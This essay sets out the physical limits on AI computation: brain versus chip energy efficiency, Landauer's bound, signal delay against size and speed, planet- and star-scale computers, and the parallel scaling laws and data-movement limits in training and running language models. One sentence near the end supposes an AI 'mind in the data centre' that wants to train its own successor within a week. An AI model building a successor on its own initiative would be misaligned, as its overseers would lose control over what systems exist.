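An AI's computers, like the parts of a brain, need energy, give off heat and take time to pass signals to one another. Some of the brain's limits come from biology, and a machine could escape them. Others apply to any device with a brain's size and power, so they would restrict a superintelligence too.

Electronics can carry signals millions of times faster than nerves do. Energy and heat limits are harder to overcome. The faster a machine thinks, the smaller it must be for its parts to communicate as readily as the parts of a brain do.

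### What limits a brain

The adult brain accounts for about 2% of the body's weight and 20% of its energy use, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025). That comes to about 20 watts, enough to run a light bulb. In infants, the brain's share of energy use is closer to 50%. Our ancestors had to find the food to supply this energy, so a brain that used more energy helped them only if it let them get more food than it used.

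Nerve signals travel slowly, at about 100 metres a second in the fastest fibres and 10 or less in many thin ones. A neuron can fire up to about a thousand times a second, but the energy supply keeps the average below once a second in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

Wiring also takes up space. The fibres that join neurons fill about 60% of the cortex's grey matter, and a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about four kilometres of them. Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but they push neurons further apart, so the signals have further to travel.

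The cortex uses much more energy to move information around than to compute with it. Levy and Calvert (2021) compared the two uses in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. A preprint of their study, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. The rest of the brain's 20 watts has other uses, including running other brain regions and maintaining cells, or is lost as heat when cells turn glucose into usable fuel.

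The exact ratio of energy used for communication to energy used for computation depends on what counts as computation. In the first version of their paper, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), Levy and Calvert estimated that computation used 0.2 watts and communication just over 20 times as much. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) attributed 99.998% of the energy used within a single neuron to communication. The estimates vary widely, but in each of them communication uses far more energy than computation.

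The same is true of chips. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that a chip uses about 20 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) to add two 32-bit numbers, and about 64,000 times as much to fetch them from memory. A machine the size of a brain would therefore share the brain's problem with wiring, but not most of its other problems:

| Limit | In a brain | In an electronic device of the same size |
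|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | Up to about 100 metres a second | Up to 300,000 kilometres a second, the speed of light |
| Switching rate | Up to about 1,000 times a second | Billions of times a second |
| Power | About 20 watts, from food | Whatever its cooling can cope with |
| Temperature | Close to 37°C | Whatever its materials can stand |
| Wiring | Fills most of the grey matter | Also takes up space and energy |

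### The least energy a computation needs

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit could be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is certainly 0, so the memory has half as many possible states as before. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total number of possible states to fall, so the surroundings must gain some, and they do this by taking in heat. The least heat that erasing one bit can release is:

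k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per degree, T is the temperature in degrees above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature the result is about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, or about 0.02 electronvolts. An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains by crossing one volt.

A computer that adds two 32-bit numbers and then discards them erases about 32 bits, so Landauer's bound for the addition is about 9 × 10<sup>−20</sup> joules. A real chip uses 20 femtojoules, about 200,000 times as much.

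Steven Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, attributes much of this gap to the different voltages that switches and wires need. A transistor, the switch in a chip, uses a voltage to raise or lower a barrier against electrons. At room temperature some electrons get over a low barrier by chance, so a reliable switch needs about 0.5 volts. A wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.0007 volts. Using one voltage for both is simplest, but the energy needed to charge a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires use about half a million times as much energy as they would at the lower voltage.

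Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, thinks the waste is very hard but not impossible to avoid. Engineers could put a tiny voltage booster next to each transistor, or invent a switch that works at a thousandth of a volt. Laboratories have demonstrated some of these ideas, but nobody has made them work in a commercial chip, and he does not expect anyone to do so soon.

Physics also limits how fast a device can compute and how much it can store. Bremermann's limit, which follows from quantum mechanics and the energy contained in matter, is about 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second for each kilogram of computer. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information fits into a region of a given size and energy. For an object with the brain's size and mass, the bound is about 2.5 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits, while a common estimate of the brain's storage is 10<sup>15</sup>. A machine at Bremermann's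 limit would have to use its entire mass as energy, so it would resemble a nuclear explosion. Both limits are too high to affect any machine that people know how to build.

### Is the brain already close to the limit?

If the brain does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 20 watts, each operation uses about seven million times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit. By this measure, a machine could be millions of times more efficient than a brain. Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the gap was a factor of about a million.

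The blogger Jacob Cannell disagrees. In *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, he argues that no conventional computer with the same size and power consumption could be much more efficient than a brain.

He calculates that a switch using only 0.02 electronvolts per bit would be wrong 49% of the time, which makes it useless. At 0.1 electronvolts it is wrong about 1% of the time, and at one electronvolt it is hardly ever wrong. He then treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) long, and assumes that a bit uses at least one electronvolt on every tile it crosses. The brain has about a billion metres of wiring. If each stretch carries ten bits a second, the wiring needs about one watt.

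Cannell then estimates the energy used by synapses, the junctions where one neuron affects another. A synapse roughly multiplies the incoming signal by the strength of the connection. Cannell assumes that the more precise synapses do this as accurately as an 8-bit number allows. The brain represents quantities by the number of electrical charges, which is noisy, so each such multiplication takes about 100,000 charges. All the synapses together need between 0.1 and 1 watt. Cannell estimates that the whole brain uses 10 watts, so he concludes that its energy use is within about a factor of ten of the minimum for its size.

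If he is right, a machine that matched the brain would already have used up most of the possible gains in conventional hardware, so it could not make itself a million times more efficient by designing better chips of the same kind. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* doubted that the speed of AI progress depends on this, because the program matters as well as the hardware.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a reply by a blogger called DaemonicSigil, objects that Cannell's minimum is not a law of physics. A reliable bit needs more than 0.02 electronvolts to hold its value, but a machine could recover most of that energy when it erased the bit. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally could use as little as 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's analogue method. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting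 through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

Cannell answered that he meant only conventional computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat, and accepted that he should have said so more consistently. Machines that recover that energy may never be practical at room temperature, and few people are working on them.

Critics also disputed Cannell's minimum energy for conventional wires, which is about 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had offered a prize for checking Cannell's claims, reproduces one of their calculations in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. A 100-metre coaxial cable carrying one watt of signal loses 0.906 watts as heat. In theory the cable could carry 160 billion bits a second, so the loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Oldenziel, who describes himself as a layman,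 had given a talk supporting Cannell's view but became much more sceptical. He now thinks the model of a wire as a row of tiles is probably invalid.

The cable is a counterexample to a universal minimum energy use for wires, but it is more than two centimetres thick, so few would fit in a skull. Fitting a billion metres of wiring into 1.4 litres requires extremely thin wires, which waste more energy. Byrnes calls it a remarkable coincidence that his own voltage-based estimate for ordinary chips is close to Cannell's supposed minimum.

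Levy and Calvert find that a neuron's computation uses about 100 million times the ideal amount of energy, which seems to contradict Cannell even more sharply. Both results could be correct, because Levy and Calvert compare the neuron with the best possible number of bits per joule, whereas Cannell compares the brain with a noisy analogue machine that needs many charges for each operation. A brain may be far less efficient than physics allows and still be close to the best that anyone can build from ordinary switches and wires.

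Even if Cannell's conclusion is correct, it limits how much thinking a machine can do per watt, not in total, and a data centre can use millions of watts.

### A brain beside an AI chip

Comparing a brain with a chip requires an estimate of how much computation the brain does. Joseph Carlsmith produced the most thorough one in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that it would take more than 10<sup>21</sup>. Cannell agrees with the middle of this range, but criticizes the report for including too many poorly informed estimates and ignoring the energy used by wiring, which he thinks rules out the highest figures.

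Landauer's bound limits a brain running on 20 watts at body temperature to about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bit erasures a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations per second than that.

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, does about 2.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second with 16-bit numbers and uses about 1,000 watts. If a brain does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the chip can match it on about 450 watts. The brain uses about 20, which makes it about 22 times as efficient. At 10<sup>17</sup> the brain would be more than 2,000 times as efficient, but at 10<sup>13</sup> the chip would be four or five times as efficient as the brain. The claim that the brain is far more efficient than a computer therefore depends on an uncertain estimate of how many operations the brain does.

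Memory is a bigger problem for the chip than arithmetic. Cannell estimates that the brain has about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, each storing about five bits. That is 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or 125,000 gigabytes. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory, so it would take about 650 of them, using 650 kilowatts, just to hold one brain's connections.

The chips would also have to keep reading those connections. A B200 can read about 8,000 gigabytes a second, so it needs 24 milliseconds to read its own memory once. If every step of thought used every connection, the 650 chips could take only about 40 steps a second, compared with about 100 in the brain, based on Cannell's estimate of 10 milliseconds a step. The machine would then think more slowly than a person, although its transistors switch a million times faster than neurons fire.

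In the time the 650 chips take to read the connections once, they could do the arithmetic for many copies of the same mind, so they would not necessarily achieve less than one brain. Cannell calculated that a thousand chips of 2021 could run about a thousand copies at once, on a kilowatt or less for each. Such hardware is therefore much better at running a thousand minds at ordinary speed than one mind at a thousand times that speed.

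A brain stores each connection's strength at the synapse that uses it, so only the neurons' signals have to travel. Cannell estimates that moving all the connection strengths of a brain-sized network three centimetres to a processor would take about 3,000 joules each time, or 300 kilowatts at a hundred times a second. Sending only the signals over the same distance would take about a ten-thousandth of that. A chip that stored each connection strength where it used it could save energy in the same way, and some engineers are trying to build such "neuromorphic" chips.

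*Information Thermodynamics* gives an even wider gap, between the brain's 10 to 20 watts and about 400 kilowatts for the Blue Brain Project's supercomputer. But that project simulated brain tissue in biological detail. A program can play chess without simulating a grandmaster's neurons, so the power needed to simulate a brain is a poor guide to the power needed to match its abilities.

### Size against speed

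A nerve signal travelling at 10 metres a second takes a hundredth of a second to cross 10 centimetres of brain. In the same time, light in a glass fibre travels 2,000 kilometres, about the distance from Madrid to Berlin. A machine that thought at human speed could therefore spread over much of a continent, and signals between its parts would take no longer than signals between the two sides of a brain.

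A faster machine has to be smaller. Suppose that a brain works in ticks of a thousandth of a second, so that a signal crosses it in ten ticks. A machine with ticks of a billionth of a second has only ten billionths of a second for the same ten ticks. Light in fibre travels two metres in that time, so the machine can be only about two metres wide. In general:

greatest width = 2,000 kilometres ÷ speed relative to a brain

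The table also shows the power such a machine would need, assuming that the brain does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and that power is proportional to speed. These figures include the power for arithmetic but not for the extra chips that a large memory needs.

| Speed relative to a brain | Greatest width | Power at the brain's efficiency | Power at a B200's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 kilometres | 20 watts | 450 watts |
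| 1,000 | 2 kilometres | 20 kilowatts | 450 kilowatts |
| 10,000 | 200 metres | 200 kilowatts | 4.5 megawatts |
| 1,000,000 | 2 metres | 20 megawatts | 450 megawatts |

A thousand times human speed looks easy by this measure, since a data centre can supply 450 kilowatts well within two kilometres. A million times human speed is far out of reach of today's chips, because 450 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station, would melt a machine two metres wide.

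The rule about width assumes that the machine's distant parts need to exchange signals as often, per thought, as those of a brain. A design that did more of its work locally could be larger. Brains already work locally to some extent. Two neurons in the same millimetre-wide column of cortex have about a 1 in 100 chance of being directly connected, compared with about 1 in a million for two distant neurons.

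Heat limits how fast a machine the size of a brain can run. A B200 gives off its 1,000 watts through about 16 square centimetres of silicon, or about 600,000 watts per square metre. A brain-sized ball has a surface area of about 0.06 square metres. If engineers could cool it as well as they cool the chip, it could give off nearly 40 kilowatts, about two thousand times as much as a brain. That would allow about two thousand times the brain's speed if the machine were as efficient as a brain, but only about eighty times if it were as efficient as a B200, even assuming engineers could fit in the memory.

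Cannell gets a similar answer from his figure of 10 watts. At a thousand times the speed, a brain-sized machine would use 10 kilowatts and run about as hot as a graphics chip. At a million times, it would use 10 megawatts, and if it could lose heat only by radiation, its surface would be hotter than the sun's.

Making the machine smaller would shorten its wires but concentrate its heat. Cannell thinks a brain is probably about ten times as wide as its parts require. A machine a tenth as wide, using the same power, would have to lose a hundred times as much heat through each square centimetre. This limit is partly biological, because engineers can cool a surface far better than blood cools a brain. But heat would limit the machine again as soon as its designer used the smaller size to run it faster.

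### Ten thousand times as fast

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current hardware could think 10,000 times faster than a person. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while they estimate that the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Suppose a machine must switch a thousand times in sequence to do the work of one nerve impulse. At a billion switches a second, it can do the work of a million impulses a second, 10,000 times the neuron's rate.

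They do not claim that a thousand switches would fully simulate a real neuron. Their figure covers the information an impulse carries, not the calculation that determines whether a neuron fires, though they would be surprised if that calculation needed many more than a thousand sequential steps. They describe the comparison as a lower bound on what is physically possible.

The claim seems physically reasonable. A machine with this speed could be up to 200 metres wide, and 4.5 megawatts is modest for a data centre. But the argument is based on the number of switches and leaves out memory. If a brain takes a hundred steps a second, a machine 10,000 times faster takes a million. Reading every connection from main memory at each step would take about sixteen million B200s, and reading only one connection in a hundred would still take about 160,000. The machine would need far fewer chips if they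 kept each connection beside the circuit that used it, but most hardware in today's data centres isn't built that way.

Cannell's view of speed is compatible with theirs, though it sounds like the opposite. He points out that people recognise objects and do other difficult tasks in a tenth of a second to a second, which gives the brain time for only about a dozen to a hundred steps. A program could hardly use fewer, so he concludes that no mind on conventional hardware will think much faster than an artificial brain running at the same clock rate. But the artificial brain could have a much faster clock than a biological one if its designers could supply the power and remove the heat.

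### Fast minds in slow surroundings

Suppose someone did build a mind a million times as fast as a person. An internet reply that takes a tenth of a second would seem to take about 28 hours. A sentence that takes a person one second to say would seem to last more than eleven days. Such a mind would have to use the network as people once used letters carried by ship. It could ask many questions at once, keep its own copy of anything it often needed, and do other work until the replies came.

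Hutter considered how a society of fast minds inside computers would look to the people outside. For a while the outsiders could record what happened and study it in slow motion, falling steadily further behind. Once their equipment could no longer keep up, they could measure only general features, such as how much heat the computers gave off. The insiders might slow down to talk to them, but a human brain can take in only a limited amount of information. If the insiders compressed their messages perfectly, outsiders who listened in could not tell the messages from random noise.

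The inhabitants of a virtual world might not notice it speeding up, because if everything in it ran a thousand times faster, including the clocks and the inhabitants themselves, life there would feel the same as before. Hutter therefore asks whether an explosion that neither insiders nor outsiders experience has really happened.

But not everything in a physical machine can speed up, because the speed of light is fixed. Two halves of a virtual world that run on computers 100 metres apart need half a millionth of a second to exchange a signal. The insiders could not notice this delay at human speed, but at a million times human speed it would seem to last half a second and make conversations between the two halves awkward. The faster the insiders ran, the further away distant parts of their world would seem.

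Hutter also distinguishes two ways for computing to grow. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever better computer, until it is "computronium", the best computer that the matter could form. In an outward explosion, more and more matter becomes computers of the same quality. Signal delays are a much bigger problem for outward growth, since each addition at the edge is farther from the opposite side.

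### Computers the size of planets and stars

A computer that grew outward on one world could at most use the whole planet. In a 1999 paper, the futurist Anders Sandberg studied how size, density, energy and signal delays would limit such "Jupiter brains". Light would take 42 thousandths of a second to cross a machine the size of the Earth, even if it could travel straight through the middle. That is about four times as long as a nerve signal takes to cross a brain. If the machine's thinking required as many exchanges between its far sides as a brain's does, it would think at about a quarter of human speed, despite having vastly more computing power.

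An even larger computer could consist of a swarm of satellites that surrounds a star and collects most of its light. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting of about 25 researchers who considered how astronomers might detect such machines. It puts the signal delay around a star like the sun at about ten minutes, 60,000 times the brain's 10 milliseconds. A thought that takes a person one second would take about seventeen hours if it had to involve the whole swarm in the way it involves the brain.

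A designer could reduce the delay by packing the satellites closer to the star, but they would be hotter. By Landauer's bound, a cold computer needs less energy for each bit it erases. But it gets rid of heat much more slowly, because the heat a surface radiates grows with the fourth power of its temperature. Halving the temperature halves the energy per bit and cuts the heat that can escape to a sixteenth, so the same surface supports only an eighth as many erasures a second. Curtis and colleagues note that hot, compact swarms compute faster for their mass but less efficiently than cold ones.

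They are more interested in swarms around the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies, where much more power may be available. Delays there would range from days to years. They think delay may matter more than power to whether such a swarm is one mind or a loose federation of smaller ones.

A single mind of this size would need to think at several speeds. Nearby satellites could work quickly on their own problems and rarely combine their results, while slower processes set goals for the whole. Some participants thought a brain organised this way might have no maximum size. These machines are pure speculation, but the delays follow from the speed of light, which no intelligence is known to be able to change.

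Large swarms might also move data by physically carrying it. A radio link that carried a few billion bits a second would need most of a day to send the data on a ten-terabyte disk. For a swarm with a radius of about 3.3 light years around a black hole ten million times as heavy as the sun, Curtis and colleagues calculate that moving about a zettabyte, or a trillion gigabytes, would take tens of thousands of years either by such a link or on an orbiting satellite. A short question sent by radio from the edge of the swarm to its centre would get its answer after about six and a half years.

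## How much many machines gain over one

A thousand machines in a data centre rarely finish a job a thousand times as fast as one, even though they are close enough together to avoid the delays that would slow a swarm of satellites. Some steps have to wait for others, and the machines spend time exchanging results.

### Amdahl's limit and Gustafson's reply

Suppose a job takes one machine 100 hours. Five of those hours are spent on steps that must be done in order, and any number of machines can share the other 95. Ten machines finish in 14.5 hours, about seven times as fast as one. A thousand machines finish the shared part in under six minutes but still need five hours for the rest, so the whole job goes only 19.6 times as fast. The job always takes at least five hours, so adding machines can never make it more than 20 times as fast.

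If s is the share of the time that goes on steps nobody can divide, N machines speed the job up by a factor of:

1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, although Amdahl (1967) made the argument without an equation. He observed that about 40% of the instructions computers ran were housekeeping to manage data. He thought designers might cut this share by half but were very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Because the housekeeping seemed to be sequential, he concluded that extra processors could make a computer at most five to seven times as fast.

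Two decades later, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories ran three scientific programs on 1,024 processors. The programs ran between 1,016 and 1,021 times as fast as they would have on one. The steps that were not divided among processors took 0.4% to 0.8% of the time, which by Amdahl's law should have limited the gain to between about 110 and 200. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) explained that people who get a more powerful machine usually run a larger job that takes about as long as the old one, such as a simulation with a finer grid. Processors can share most of the added work.

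Suppose a thousand machines spend 100 hours on such a job, and for five of those hours only one machine has anything to do. A single machine would need those five hours plus 95,000 more, so the thousand machines are 950 times as fast. Gustafson's formula for this is:

s + (1 − s) × N

The two laws agree once both use the same s. As *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains, Gustafson's s is a share of the run time on many machines. The five hours are 5% of the run on a thousand machines but only about 0.005% of the 95,005 hours on one. With this smaller s, Amdahl's law also gives 950.

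Gustafson's reply is convincing for anyone who wants to solve a larger problem in the same time, but the limit on speeding up the original problem remains. With a thousand machines, forecasters can produce a much more detailed weather forecast overnight, but they can't produce the old forecast in a thousandth of the time if some of its steps have to follow one another.

### When more machines make a job slower

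Neither law includes the cost of coordination. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, adds it and gives the speed-up as:

N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

Here a represents waiting, as when machines queue for the same file, and b represents the delay from keeping their copies of data consistent. If b is zero, the formula is Amdahl's law with a in place of s. The term with b grows much faster than the number of machines because it is proportional to the number of pairs of machines. Ten machines form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

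The table shows the speed-up if a is 0.05 and b is either zero or 0.0001:

| Machines | Waiting only | Waiting and consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 97 | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | Just under 20 | 0.95 |

With both a and b included, speed peaks at N = √((1 − a)/b), or about 97 machines. Each machine added after that slows the system because it adds more coordination than useful work, and ten thousand machines are slower than one. Gunther compares this to Brooks's law, a rule of thumb in software engineering that adding people to a late project makes it later.

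The amount of each kind of overhead depends on the job. Searching a large text involves almost none of either, since each machine can search its own pages. An online booking system has both, because all its copies must agree on which seats are free.

Gunther's formula is useful for describing a system that has been measured, but it does not give a and b for a new system, and a better design can lower both. Machines can often reach a shared result without every pair exchanging data. If a thousand machines each hold a number and all of them need the total, they can pass along a running sum and then the result. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that each machine needs to receive only about two numbers, whether there are ten machines or ten thousand. AI training relies heavily on such totals, so the peak at 97 machines is not a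 forecast for an AI cluster.

### Dividing one AI model among thousands of chips

A language model consists of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers that each process the output of the layer before. To train it, engineers have it predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, throughout a batch of text. The computer then works backwards through the layers to find which small change to each parameter would have improved the predictions. It makes all these changes, together called the gradient, at once and then starts on the next batch.

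Each step begins with the parameters that the last step produced, so the steps have to run in sequence, as do the layers within a step. Engineers can divide the rest of the work in four ways:

| What they divide | What each chip does | What it must exchange |
|---|---|---|
| The data (data parallelism) | Runs a copy of the model on part of the batch | Gradients, about two numbers per parameter, once a step |
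| The series of layers (pipeline parallelism) | Runs a few of the layers | Its results for each token, when the token moves to another chip's layers |
| Each layer (tensor parallelism) | Does part of every multiplication | Partial results, after every one or two multiplications |
| The experts (expert parallelism) | Runs some of the model's specialised parts | Its results for each token, on the way to an expert and back |

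Dividing the data needs the fewest exchanges, but each one is large. Each copy of a trillion-parameter model has to receive almost two trillion numbers per step. Each copy also has to fit in memory. Engineers can save memory by storing only a share of the parameters on each chip, which fetches the rest just before it needs them. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues calculate in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) that this takes at least 1.5 times as much communication. But a chip can fetch parameters during other calculations, so the extra communication need not add much time.

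Dividing a model's successive layers among groups of chips requires little communication but can leave chips idle. With eight groups, if the whole batch moves through together, only one group works at a time. If engineers instead cut the batch into 64 pieces and send them through one after another, each group is idle about 10% of the time.

Dividing each layer of a model among chips requires the most frequent communication. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) counts four exchanges per layer, or 400 for a 100-layer model. Engineers therefore divide layers only among small groups of chips with the fastest links.

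Mixture-of-experts models send each token to only a few specialised parts of a layer, called experts. Fan and colleagues point out that this limits how much data each chip has to send, however many chips share the experts. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) describes dividing a model by expert as "enormously cheaper" than dividing each layer.

Large training runs combine these methods. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* reports that the developers of Falcon-180B divided the data 64 ways, the series of layers eight ways and each layer eight ways, so they could use 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. Combining methods keeps communication down because the traffic depends on the number of slices in each method, while the number of chips is the product of those numbers.

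Even specialists can misjudge how much work many chips will do together. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers planned to use 1,024 chips. The chips did less work than the developers had estimated, given how they had divided the model's expert subnetworks and the network they were using. To stay on schedule, they increased the number of chips to 1,536 and kept adjusting the division of work during a run of about 73 days.

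Other developers have used many more chips with little waste. Fan and colleagues at Nvidia trained a two-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 chips, which together did 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second. When they went from 4,096 chips to 12,288, each chip kept 98% of its speed, so three times as many chips did 2.94 times as much work per second. But this is a gain of Gustafson's kind, because the amount of work grew with the number of chips, so it does not show that three times as many chips could finish the same training step in a third of the time.

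### Why the batch cannot usefully grow forever

The easiest way to use more chips in training is to process more text in each step. This helps only up to a point, for the same reason that pollsters do not question everyone in the country. The gradient from each batch of text estimates the best direction in which to change the model's parameters. A larger batch makes the estimate more precise, but once the direction is clear, further precision adds little.

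*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) introduced a measure of how noisy the gradient is, the noise scale. The progress from one step is approximately:

greatest possible progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

If the noise scale is four million tokens, increasing the batch from 40,000 tokens to 400,000 gives about nine times as much progress per step. Increasing it from four million to 40 million gives only 1.8 times as much, for ten times the computation. Researchers call the batch size at which returns start to fall quickly the critical batch size. They can estimate it during training, with little extra computation, by comparing the gradients from individual chips with the average over all of them.

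The critical batch size grows as a model improves, because it takes more text to reveal a good model's remaining mistakes, just as it takes a much larger poll to detect a lead of a fifth of a point than a lead of twenty points. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the useful batch size depends mainly on how much text the model trains on and hardly at all on the model's size.

The critical batch size grows more slowly than the amount of training text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses an estimate of 22.91 × D<sup>0.47</sup> tokens, where D is the total number of tokens in training. That gives about 10 million tokens for a trillion tokens of text and 87 million for a hundred trillion. At the critical batch size, training on a hundred times as much text therefore takes more than eleven times as many steps. Epoch AI quotes the same formula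 with 17.75 in place of 22.91, which makes the batches smaller but leaves this ratio the same.

Gustafson assumed that the part of a job that isn't split among machines takes about the same time as the job grows. This assumption fails for AI training, because a larger model needs more text, and training on more text takes more steps in sequence.

A shortage of text could make the problem worse. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained models repeatedly on the same text, as developers may have to do when they run out of new material. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did best with batches of about 260,000 tokens, much smaller than usual for a model of that size. The noise from small batches probably kept it from fitting the repeated text too closely. In the same amount of time, a small batch on few chips sometimes produced a better model than a large batch on many. Min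 estimates that near-optimal training of a 70-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens of unique text would require more than twenty years of steps run one after another. This is a long extrapolation from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, but buying more chips would not remove a limit of this kind.

### When moving data takes over

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these constraints in a theoretical model of how large a three-month training run could be. They found that chips would start to spend much of their time waiting for data above about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, and that no number of chips could finish the run in time above about 10<sup>31</sup>. Their detailed results for models without mixture-of-experts layers, trained on Nvidia's H100 chip, are about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>31</sup>.

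The lower limit arises because a larger run needs more chips, so each chip gets a smaller piece of every multiplication. Multiplying two square tables of numbers, each d numbers wide, takes about 2d<sup>3</sup> operations but moves only about 3d<sup>2</sup> numbers in and out of memory. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. Once the tables are narrower than about 900 numbers, an H100 can calculate faster than it can read the data. Communication between chips creates a similar problem. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set the limit at the point where chips fall below 80% of the rate one chip can sustain alone.

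Faster chips do not necessarily raise the calculated limit. It is slightly lower for the H100 than for the older A100, because the H100's arithmetic improved more than its memory and links did.

Latency sets an upper limit on the size of a training run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a model with a hundred layers, each of which does two multiplications in sequence on the way forward and two on the way back, for a total of 400 per training step. They allow nine millionths of a second for each multiplication, including communication, so a step takes at least 3.6 thousandths of a second. In three months, the model could complete about 2.2 billion steps and, at four million tokens a step, train on about 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens. By a common rule of thumb, that is enough text for a model with about 440 trillion parameters, and the whole run would take about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP.

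These limits are very sensitive to the assumptions. Doubling the batch, halving the number of layers or halving the delay would each quadruple the upper limit. The lower limit also changes a great deal, as these results from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph and from Epoch AI show:

| Change to the assumptions | Largest efficient three-month run |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP |
| A tenth of the latency | 1 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
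| The fastest links between all chips, not just groups of eight | 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Both | 5 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| Useful batch grows as D<sup>0.47</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Useful batch grows as fast as the AI company DeepSeek found | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> |

The reasoning behind the limits is sound, but the figure of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP is uncertain. The lower limit could be more than a hundred thousand times higher, depending on how quickly the useful batch grows, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the highest figure rather optimistic. They also leave out hardware failures, which would make real runs less efficient. Cost may constrain training before either limit does. They calculate that 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

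Hardware and software have both improved since then. Nvidia sells its GB300 chips in racks that join 72 of them with its fastest links, while the standard H100 machine joined eight. This is a step towards the fast links in the table, although the new chips also calculate faster and so need more data. The methods Fan and colleagues describe carry out much of the remaining communication while the chips calculate. They regard latency as a small part of the delay for the large messages typical in training, which suggests that today's runs are still far from the upper limit.

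Their cluster was too small to test the lower limit. In three months it could do about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and reaching 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> in that time would take about 2.4 million of the same chips at the same speed.

When Epoch AI published its account of the limits, the largest known run had used about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. It expected runs to reach the lower limit, 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, in about three years, though its own growth rate of four to five times a year implies closer to four years. Genewein and colleagues estimated that the largest runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade. If that rate continued after 2024, the largest runs of late 2026 would use about 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the lower limit. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that runs of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would likely be feasible by the end of the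 decade. Such a run would be ten times the lower limit but a hundredth of the upper one, so it might be possible but wasteful.

A shorter deadline lowers both limits sharply, because they depend on the square of the time available. In one week instead of thirteen, the largest efficient run falls to about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the largest possible run to about 10<sup>29</sup>. More chips would not let the mind in the data centre exceed the second limit if it wanted to train a successor within a week. It would need a method with fewer sequential steps, or hardware with shorter delays.

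### A faster thought or more thoughts

The same distinction applies to using a trained model. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Developers with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies, but each answer takes as long as before.

Splitting each layer of a model among several chips speeds up a single answer because the chips can work on the same token at once, though they have to exchange results at every layer. Assigning different layers to different chips doesn't speed up the answer, since each token still has to pass through every layer in order. *Inference economics of language models* treats this second method as another way of dividing a batch of requests, like running more copies of the model.

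Latency then limits the speed of one line of thought. With the hundred layers and nine-microsecond delays that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume for training, each token takes at least 1.8 milliseconds, so the model can write at most about 550 tokens, or around 400 words, a second. That is more than a hundred times as fast as people talk. Adding chips would not raise this limit. Engineers could raise it by shortening the delays, using fewer layers, or having a small model guess several tokens ahead for the large one to check all at once.

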